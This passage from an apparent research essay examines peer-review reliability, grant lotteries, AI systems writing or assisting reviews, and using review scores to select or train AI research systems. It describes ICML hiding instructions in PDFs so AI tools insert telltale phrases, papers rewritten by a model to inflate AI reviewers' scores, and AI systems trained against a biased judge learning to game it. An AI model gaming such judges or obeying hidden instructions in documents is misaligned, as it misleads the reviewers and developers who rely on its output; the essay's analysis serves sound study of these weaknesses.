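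Conferences can also cause errors that a paper's reviewers share. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes a trial in which 134 junior reviewers each assessed one of 19 papers. Those who were told that a similar conference had rejected the paper scored it almost one point lower on a 10-point scale. An earlier rejection is only weak evidence about a paper, because committees often disagree. If a conference tells all of a paper's reviewers about an earlier rejection, adding more reviewers won't remove the effect.

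Whether extra reviewers are worthwhile depends on whether they are volunteers or paid. At the two hours per review assumed earlier, three more reviews per paper would have taken NeurIPS volunteers about 184,000 hours in 2026. The Norwegian Foundation Dam pays its reviewers 220 kroner per review, according to Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. Increasing the number of first-round reviewers from three to six for all 1,043 proposals in 2018 would have cost about 690,000 kroner, less than one average grant. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the reliability of the average score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.60.

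Conferences short of reviewers could train new ones. ICML invited the 52 junior reviewers who had written the best reviews in Stelmakh's trial to review for the 2020 conference, and gave them a senior researcher to consult. Area chairs said that 30% of the junior reviewers' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14% for the main pool. It's unclear how much of the difference came from choosing the best novices and how much from mentoring them. Good reviews also don't necessarily agree with each other.

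### Discussion among reviewers

Discussion can make a committee's members agree more without making their judgments more accurate. Comparing separate committees' judgments of the same paper before and after discussion helps show whether this has happened. If discussion brings out facts about the paper, the committees should agree more with each other afterward.

At ESA in 2018, the rank correlation between the two committees was 0.46 when reviewers had written their reviews alone, according to Bast's article in Communications of the ACM. It rose to 0.63 after they had discussed each paper, a statistically significant increase. The share of pairs of papers that both committees put in the same order rose from about 73% to about 82%. The committees then compared the remaining borderline papers against one another and voted, and the correlation fell to 0.58. In Bast's experience, reviewers change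 their minds once, after reading the other reviews, and then stick to their opinions.

In four mock NIH panels, discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, had 42 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications for cancer research. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Alpha rose from 0.09 before the meetings to 0.67 afterward within panels, and fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between panels.

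The rules probably exaggerate the gain in agreement within panels, because three assigned reviewers announce their final scores and other members have to say so if they want to score outside that range. The fall in agreement between panels may partly reflect range restriction, since each panel discussed only the better half of its applications. But a comparison of 12 applications that at least two panels discussed also suggests that agreement fell. The gap between the panels' average scores for the same application grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, an increase just short of statistical significance.

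Two panels each gave one application an average initial score of 3.0, on a scale where 1 is best, but then drifted apart. One panel's average stayed at 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers had moved to 4 when the chair remarked that 4 was a very favorable score given the serious concerns they had raised. All three then switched to 5 because their view of what the numbers meant had changed, without anyone raising a new fact about the research. Pier and colleagues counted 71 such exchanges about scoring across the four meetings.

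Two earlier studies also found that discussion didn't improve reliability. In one, a Finnish experiment cited by Pier and colleagues, two panels reviewed the same 65 applications. In the other, reviewers judged the quality of medical care, and discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs. ESA may have done better because its reviewers were discussing finished papers, where someone who has found a flaw can point to it. It was also a single small conference with unusually diligent discussions.

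The first reviewer to speak in a discussion may also sway the others. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 ICML papers that were likely to be borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the other half, they reversed the order. Reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment.

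The requests changed who spoke first often enough to test the theory. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. But ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts and could easily be due to chance. Based on the 95% confidence interval, having a supporter speak first probably raises a paper's chance of acceptance by at most one percentage point.

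In both groups, reviewers moved toward the average of their initial scores. The spread of scores for a paper shrank by about a fifth, while the mean score across all papers barely changed. An area chair can calculate an average without a discussion, so discussion helps only when someone corrects a mistake. Bast suggests that conferences drop the long debates over borderline papers and spend the time explaining the scoring scale in advance.

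### Feedback and training

Hesselberg and colleagues tested whether reviewers would agree more if they knew how their scores compared with other reviewers'. They randomly divided 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam into two groups. One group received two one-page reports comparing each reviewer's average score and spread of scores with the whole committee's. The other received a single report with general information about the previous round.

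The individual reports made no detectable difference to how far apart reviewers' scores were. The average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points out of 10 in the group with individual reports, and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other group. Every reviewer got some kind of report and had also gained another year of experience, so the trial can't show whether feedback caused the improvement in both groups.

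The later analysis of Norwegian grant reviews helps explain the result. Habitual harshness and generosity caused very little of the disagreement, so a report that helps reviewers correct those habits can't reduce it much. The reports cost almost nothing to produce from a spreadsheet, and 17 of the 18 reviewers who answered a survey about the individual version wanted to receive it again.

Training looks more effective when the task is easier. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an experiment with an 11-minute training video on how to assign scores. The intraclass correlation was 0.89 among people who took the training and 0.61 among people who got only written information. But the participants matched descriptions to points on a scale and didn't review any proposals. Reviewers can quickly learn what each score means and still disagree about which score a proposal deserves. The *BMJ* training trial,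 which used whole manuscripts, produced only a small gain that faded within months.

### Separate scores for each criterion

Cortes and Lawrence wanted reviewers to score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, so that the committee could apply its agreed formula. Conferences have adopted separate scores more readily than formulas. NeurIPS had already tried four separate scores in 2016, and ICLR reviewers now score soundness, presentation and contribution alongside an overall rating.

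No conference seems to have tested the change by giving some reviewers one form and some the other, so there is no direct evidence that it improves agreement. At the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts separately for impact and clarity, but *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between pairs of reviewers. This result may not carry over to full papers, because the reviewers judged only short abstracts and had all submitted one themselves.

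Using the same formula for every subject could also be unfair to some of them. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 50,289 ICLR papers, warns against using average ratings to compare the quality of papers from different areas. If reviewers in one subfield habitually give lower scores, a single formula will put that subfield's papers at a disadvantage.

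Separate scores are still useful for finding out what reviewers disagree about. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that the possible causes of disagreement differ by criterion. In its account, judgments of soundness depend on reviewers' expertise, effort and means of checking the work, while judgments of novelty and significance also depend on their preferences and on the kind of research they think worth pursuing. This suggests that an area chair can ask someone to check the disputed step when reviewers disagree about soundness, but that further checking may not help when they disagree about significance.

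### Reviewing without judging importance

Since it began in 2006, *PLOS ONE* has reviewed papers only for technical soundness, which avoids disputes about importance. Reviewers agree especially little about importance, as the 2014 NeurIPS committees' answers about impact showed, although the impact question had only two possible answers, which tends to lower correlations anyway.

Review that judges only soundness relies on a criterion that reviewers often neglect. ESA's reviewers seldom mentioned correctness, and the medical reviewers missed most of the planted errors. Reviewers with nothing else to judge might check soundness more carefully, or they might approve nearly everything.

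A journal that ignores importance can also accept more papers, which Bast recommends to conferences as a simple way to reduce randomness. The benefit depends on how randomness is measured. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.58, raising the acceptance rate from 22.7% to 70% cuts arbitrariness from 49% to 19%. But the share of papers on which two committees disagree rises slightly, from 22% to 26%, and a second committee would accept 43% of the papers that the first one rejected. About as many authors as before are rejected through bad luck, though rejected authors are now a small minority.

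The life sciences journal *eLife* went further in 2023 and stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. It publishes the papers it sends out for review, along with the reviews and a short assessment by the editors. Reviewers who disagree can both have their views published, and a small difference between them no longer determines whether the paper appears. However, editors still make a yes-or-no decision about sending each submission out, before they have seen any reviews. Employers also have to read the assessment to judge a paper's quality, instead of relying on the journal's name.

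### Lotteries among good proposals

Some funders now use reviewers to remove weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. 冯 (2026) counts 11 new cases since 2022 in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Nature*.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses the most cautious version of the funding lottery. It tried lotteries in one program for postdoctoral researchers from 2018 to 2020 before extending them to all its programs, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*. A statistical model gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks, and if that range crosses the funding line, the panel may draw lots. SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* describes the draw as an option for proposals of the same quality, so most decisions still follow the scores.

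In 2024 the SNSF hired outside evaluators to examine its new procedures, including the lottery option. The SNSF's *External analysis completed* reports that applicants and reviewers generally received the changes well but that the SNSF should explain them better. The evaluation relied largely on surveys and interviews, and the summary gives no evidence on whether the lottery led to better or worse research.

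The British Academy leaves much more to chance. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked applications for grants of up to £10,000 against a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and a lottery decides which of those get funded. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy funded 244 of more than 1,200 applications, or 19%. If the usual 60% passed, each application that passed had about a one-in-three chance of being funded.

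Before the lottery, the British Academy's program received about 600 applications per round. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the program with two of the Academy's fellowships that had no lottery, to check that the lottery caused the later increase. They estimate that it attracted about 500 more applicants a year. Each application should take less time to assess, but assessors now have twice as many applications.

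The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian heritage won 17% of awards under the lottery, up from 11%. Their share of applications rose by about as much, from 13% to 19%. The lottery therefore seems to have helped mainly by leading more of them to apply, with little change in their chances of winning.

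A Hamburg foundation that funds innovation in higher education first holds a lottery to decide who may submit a full application. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), the share of awards going to women rose from 38% to about 47%, and the estimated cost of review fell by about 68%. The article also reports an objection from philosophers of science, who argue that a project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and questions, which experts can take into account but a lottery can't. It adds that taxpayers may dislike having their money awarded by luck.

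None of these lotteries makes decisions more reliable in the usual sense, since a second draw would pick different winners. How much they lower the quality of the winning proposals depends on how informative the scores are. If the average score has a reliability of 0.61, as it does for three NIH reviewers, then under the bell-curve model the top 19% of proposals by score average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in latent quality. Proposals drawn at random from the top 60% average only 0.5 above it, which is a large loss if the scores are valid. Drawing lots only among near-ties, as the SNSF does, loses almost nothing.

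The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 publications per award, with no comparison group. The Academy has extended its trial of awarding grants by lottery to 2028, partly to study such outcomes. Comparing winners with losers of the draw will show what the money achieves. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, made this comparison among 88 researchers who had entered a similar lottery in New Zealand.

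Testing whether reviewers choose better projects than a lottery requires a different trial, in which a funder picks some projects by rank and others by lot. Citations vary so much between NIH grants that an NIH trial would need about 2,700 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in citations.

### Consistent committees can be wrong

Most of these trials measured agreement between reviewers, which can rise without reviews getting better. Cortes and Lawrence imagined committees that accept papers by counting references, and such committees would agree perfectly. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) gives a more realistic example, in which lazy evaluators agree because they all give the median score. To check that a reform does more than raise agreement, organizers can plant errors in a few manuscripts and see whether the reform helps reviewers find them.

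The pattern of a committee's mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose two conferences each receive 1,000 good papers and wrongly reject 100 of them. The first conference's mistakes are scattered across all subjects, so every subject keeps about 90% of its good papers. The second rejects all 100 good papers on one subject. Its decisions would look more consistent in a duplicate-review experiment, but researchers would soon learn to avoid that subject.

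This argument works well for science as a whole but less well for individual researchers. Suppose a student writes one good paper a year, a laboratory writes eight, and each paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. The student has nothing accepted in half of all years. The laboratory has between two and six papers accepted in 93% of years, and none in only 0.4%. Scattered errors therefore do the most harm to people with few papers, who are often at the start of their careers. Two students with equally good papers can also end up with different jobs purely by chance.

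Consistent errors are unfair too, since they penalize everyone who works on a disfavored subject. An open lottery at least gives every qualified applicant the same chance and doesn't present bad luck as a judgment on their work. In *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025), the head of the British Academy said that rejected applicants have been more willing to accept the outcome. To reduce the harm after review, Cortes and Lawrence propose that universities and companies give less weight to how many papers a person has at leading conferences, especially when judging only a year or two of work.

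## AI systems as reviewers

Extra reviews cost much less when AI writes them. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had an AI system write one review of each of the 22,977 papers in full review. The system finished in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. How much such reviews improve a committee's verdicts depends on how often they are right and how many mistakes they share.

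### How the AAAI system writes a review

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-5. It worked through each paper in five steps:

1. The system converted the PDF into text with markup for equations and tables. The model had misread both in early tests when it had only the PDF, so it now received both versions.
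2. The model examined the paper five times, looking in turn at its story (whether the evidence supports the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related published work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
4. It reread the draft against the paper, listed unsupported claims and factual problems, and wrote a final version.
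5. A second model looked for offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

Each AI review was labeled as such, contained no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews without replacing any of them. Language models sometimes invent references, but Biswas and colleagues found no invented ones among the 1,356 citations in 100 sampled reviews. The only error they found was a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

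### What authors and committee members thought

AAAI then surveyed authors and committee members about individual reviews, both human and AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria and worse on three. The table shows the largest differences in each direction.

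| Criterion | Difference between AI and human averages |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
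| Not making technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

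The averages for human and AI reviews come from different mixes of respondents. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, and they preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may also have judged AI reviews more leniently because those reviews couldn't give their paper a low score. Respondents may also be wrong when they agree that a review "accurately identified technical errors".

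### Finding planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. The AAAI system reported 64% of them, compared with 43% when the model got a single prompt asking for a review. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The significance step had found 53% of those, so the model dropped some findings when it compiled the final review.

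Human reviewers have done much worse in similar tests. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial found less than a third of the major errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews mentioned an inserted flaw. But no human reviewed the altered AAAI papers, and errors inserted by a language model may be easier for another model to find.

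The test also didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer could score well by flagging almost everything as an error. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for AI tools that look for errors in papers.

### Checking each criticism

False alarms are easier to measure when experts check every criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 points from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the journals' own peer reviews, and the AI reviews came from three leading models of late 2025, which could open the manuscript's files and code and search the web.

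The scientists judged whether each point was correct, rated the significance of correct points from 0 to 2, and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of points that were correct, rated 2 for significance and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
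|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI systems were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more significant. Their instructions limited them to five points, while human reviews averaged about nine. This limit probably raised the AI systems' percentages, because a reviewer with only five points to make will leave out minor ones such as typos, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many points that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did.

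Many of the AI systems' mistakes came from not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. In other cases, the AI system overlooked part of the paper. Claude criticized an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation for correcting it.

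The AI systems also did work that human reviewers tend to skip. GPT-5.2 opened one paper's code and found that the text didn't make clear which of two versions of a method the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

The experts' judgments are an imperfect test. When a second scientist rated 908 of the points, the two scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on significance 60% of the time. Because most points were rated correct, much of the agreement on correctness could have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness.

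### How much AI reviewers overlap

The *Nature*-family study also measured how often two reviewers make the same criticism of the same part of a paper. It compared every point in one review with every point in the other. Between two AI reviewers, 21.0% of these pairs of points matched, compared with 3.1% between two human reviewers.

The figure for human reviewers is consistent with another result from the study, that one human reviewer raises 25.8% of the points another does. The first figure is a share of all pairs of points, while the second is a share of one reviewer's points. Two reviews with nine points each produce 81 pairs. If a quarter of the points in one review have a match in the other, that makes about 2.3 matching pairs, or 2.8% of 81. Even two identical reviews would match on only 9 of the 81 pairs, or 11%.

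By the same arithmetic, comparing pairs of points exaggerates the gap between AI and human reviewers. AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, so two identical reviews would match on about 24% of pairs. An overlap of 21.0% therefore means that at most about 88% of one AI reviewer's points also appear in another's review. That is up to 3.4 times the human figure of 25.8%, whereas comparing pairs makes it look seven times as high.

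The overlap is still large even though the three models came from three different companies, so mixing suppliers doesn't guarantee a diverse panel. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, and all three together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising any point, the three together would have raised about 61%.

A conference therefore gains most from its first AI reviewer. That reviewer covers as many of a human reviewer's points as another human would, and 26% of its points were not raised by any human reviewer. The scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. But a panel of only AI reviewers could mislead an area chair. Area chairs at NeurIPS were much more likely to repeat an issue when several reviewers had raised it, and if three AI reviewers raised the same issue out of a shared habit, it would look like a consensus.

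Baumann and colleagues found similar repetition in the wording of AI reviews. They had AI systems review 60 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, and the AI reviews of each paper were more alike than the human reviews were. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in as many as 1% of the human reviews. Their measure of similarity reflects style as well as content, so it is weaker evidence of shared errors than the comparison of individual criticisms.

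### Attention to appendices

Newer models also seem to base a larger share of their criticisms on the appendix than human reviewers do. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review papers with long appendices, which hold extra material such as proofs and additional experiments. For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix. The figure was below 30% for the older GPT-5 and 8.4% for human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

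Whether this is a bias depends on what the models find in the appendices. ICML doesn't require reviewers to read them, so an AI system that does may catch a false proof that people would miss. But Ghosh and colleagues found that the models' complaints about appendices were mostly fine technical points and requests for more experiments, and rarely concerned a paper's main idea. Only 14% of all weaknesses concerned the appendix alone.

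AI systems' tendency to criticize appendices now appears in reviews that people submit under their own names. In the reviews posted for ICLR 2027, 27.6% of criticisms involved the appendix, up from 11.3% a year earlier. If people still drew 8.4% of their criticisms from appendices and AI systems drew 62%, about 36% of the criticisms in those reviews would have come from AI. This estimate is rough, partly because appendices may also have become longer or more important.

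### Randomized experiments at conferences

Two conferences have used random assignment to test how AI affects human reviewers. For ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system that commented on reviews instead of papers (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately flagged vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could ignore the comments. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

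Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

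A revised review can be more specific without being fairer. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system pointed out that the paper already included results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3. The new request was clearer, but it demanded more work from the authors, who had already answered the original question.

At ICML in 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues compared two rules on AI use in reviewing. One banned AI completely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, a random 10% went to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were nearly identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). Reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use AI, and area chairs rated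 them slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer.

Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the experiment measures the effect of the policy and not of AI itself. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using it in ways the rule didn't allow. A program that detects AI-written text checked a sample of reviews by reviewers who had been randomly assigned to one of the two rules. It classified only 48% of the reviews written under the ban as fully human-written, and 35% of those written under the looser rule.

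A second comparison, of reviewers who read the same paper but were randomly assigned to different rules, also found almost no difference in scores. Its 95% confidence interval allows for the choice of rule to change scores by up to 0.07 points in either direction. Using AI could therefore still change a reviewer's score by up to about half a point if the looser rule increased AI use by 13 percentage points, as the detector suggests, but only by up to about 0.1 points if it increased AI use by 69 percentage points, as the survey suggests.

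### Consistency, agreement and correctness

An AI system's consistency, agreement with human reviewers and accuracy need separate tests. A system that gives a paper the same score every time can still disagree with human reviewers, and even one that agrees with them can be wrong.

Georgantas tested the first two for AIPR, a scoring tool he developed. When AIPR scored the same paper repeatedly, its scores out of 100 had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 points when the same model got only a one-paragraph prompt. But AIPR also gives different papers similar scores. A version with a cheaper model scored more than half of 300 papers between 64 and 71, so a 0.7-point change matters more than it seems to.

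Georgantas compared the tool's scores for those 300 ICLR submissions with the conference's decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the tool scored the accepted one higher 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the reviewers' average ratings.

In a sample of 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, while AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. With so few papers, the true correlation between AI and human scores could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Georgantas also chose a sample in which a sixth of the papers were orals, far more than at the conference itself, and a wider range of quality raises correlations.

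Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, compared AI scores with experts' scores for 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had made these applications famous in 1997 by showing that women needed to be much more productive than men to get the same scores. Scores from medium-sized models that a funder could run on its own computers had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with each other. The highest correlation with the experts' scores, 0.33, came from a model that had read only titles and summaries, so it may have been responding to which topics and methods experts tend to favor.

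### The ceiling on agreement

Sandström and Thelwall point out that low agreement among reviewers limits how well any other method can match them. The standard formula is

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of AI score × reliability of human score)

If an AI system measured latent quality perfectly, the true correlation and the AI score's reliability would both be 1, so the measured correlation would be the square root of the human score's reliability. The table compares this perfect AI system with one more human reviewer, using a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29, estimated from the 2014 NeurIPS committees.

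| Human score used for comparison | Correlation with another human reviewer | Correlation with a perfect AI system |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Average of four | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Average of 12 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

By this standard, AIPR's correlation of 0.52 is better than it looks, although its unusual sample makes the comparison too favorable. But the ceiling doesn't explain every weak result. The Swedish experts' scores had a correlation of about 0.59 with each other, which puts the ceiling near 0.77, far above what any of the models reached. The models may have fallen short partly because they had to rate applicants' competence without seeing their personal information.

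Matching accept-or-reject decisions is an even weaker target. In 2021, a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with a NeurIPS committee 77% of the time, as often as a second committee did. Under the bell-curve model, a judge who knew every paper's latent quality would have agreed 83% of the time. To agree more often than that, an AI system would have to predict how chance in the assignment of reviewers affected the decisions.

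Judging an AI system by its agreement with human reviewers can also reward bias, because a system that shares their biases will match them better than one that doesn't. Testing whether it finds planted errors and having experts check its individual criticisms give better evidence of whether it is right, but only on specific points. No study has shown that an AI system's overall verdict on a paper is more valid than a committee's.

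### The dispute over policy

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write reviews. They say automated review must at least preserve the diversity of reviewers' views and resist manipulation. They add that authors can already raise a paper's AI scores by having another AI system rewrite it, without improving the research. They answer the objection that people are also biased and inconsistent by arguing that human errors are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while AI systems tend to make the same errors.

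Biswas and colleagues start from the shortage of reviewers. AAAI had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues argue that AI reviews are already useful alongside human ones, and their survey supports them: 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Someone could find AI reviews useful but not want conferences to issue them.

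The two sides disagree less than it seems, since AAAI didn't replace any human reviewers and Baumann and colleagues praise the ICLR feedback trial. They mainly disagree about whether to gather evidence before or after deployment. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so it had no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions. Giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers would have provided one. AAAI also kept its exact prompts secret to make manipulation harder, while Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts.

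Bans on AI use in reviews are hard to enforce, which is an argument for official AI reviews. ICML hid instructions in its PDFs that would make an AI system insert telltale phrases into a review. It caught 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and had also submitted papers to the conference, and it rejected 497 of their submissions. But this method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, far fewer than the survey suggests involved AI. Area chairs can discount an official AI review because it is labeled, whereas they treat a secretly AI-written one as a human opinion.

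AI feedback to authors raises fewer of these problems. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML let authors use a Google tool to get comments on about 4,500 papers, and no reviewer or area chair saw the comments.

NeurIPS's 2026 *ai reviewing experiment* randomly assigns participating reviewers, separately for each paper, to review without AI, with an open-ended AI assistant, or with a more structured one. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. This removes any prejudice for or against AI, but area chairs may still favor longer reviews, as those at ICML seem to have done. A better test of accuracy would plant errors in papers and count both the errors reviewers find and the false criticisms they make.

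## AI systems that produce research and are judged by review

Developers can also use review scores to steer AI systems that write papers. They can have a system write many papers and keep the best-scoring one, or train it to write papers that score higher. Errors in the scores do harm in both cases, but more in training.

### Choosing the best of many papers

Suppose an AI system writes *n* papers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score *m* standard deviations above the mean, where *m* is 1.54 for 10 papers, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The correlation between scores and latent quality is the square root of the scores' reliability, *r*, so

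expected quality of the winner = √*r* × *m*

A perfect judge would get *m*. The table compares that judge with a single NeurIPS reviewer and a NeurIPS committee, using reliabilities estimated from the 2014 experiment. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average paper.

| Judge | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (*r* = 0.29) | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
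| Committee (*r* = 0.55) | 1.14 | 1.86 | 2.40 |
| Perfect judge | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

One reviewer choosing from 100 papers gets 54% of what a perfect judge would get, and a committee gets 74%. The single reviewer would need to choose from more than 2,000 papers to match the committee's result.

The winner's score is also partly luck. The committee's favorite out of 100 scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, but a second committee would give it only 1.38 on average. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate therefore needs new reviewers to score it.

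### Why training is riskier

In training, a judge scores a large number of outputs, and the developer adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Noise averages out over thousands of scores, but shared error, which the formula above counts as quality, remains because it depends on what the system wrote. If the judge always gives extra points for confident wording, the system can learn confident wording as readily as good research, and probably faster, because wording is easier to change.

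A judge's reliability is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. If a judge's errors were random, a system trained against it would improve slowly, but in the right direction. A perfectly consistent judge that favors confident wording would quickly train the system to sound confident, whether or not its research improved. Using such a judge only to select among papers the system already writes limits the damage, because selection, unlike training, doesn't change what the system writes.

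Baumann and colleagues showed that exploiting an AI judge takes little effort. They gave a language model the source files of 60 ICLR submissions, with an AI review of each, and told it to rewrite the papers. The model ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale.

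The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". Most of the more substantial changes added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The papers' abstracts and introductions also became more similar to each other.

A rise of 0.45 points is modest, and some of it may reflect clearer writing, which reviewers are supposed to reward. But each paper was rewritten only once, whereas training repeats the process thousands of times. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap much more than people's do, so using several AI judges would help less than it seems.

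### Ideas that looked better before anyone tested them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested whether a language model could propose research ideas as good as an expert's, which was still unclear at the time. Forty-nine researchers were each paid to write one idea for a project on prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. Software put all the ideas into the same style, and then 79 researchers rated them without knowing where they came from.

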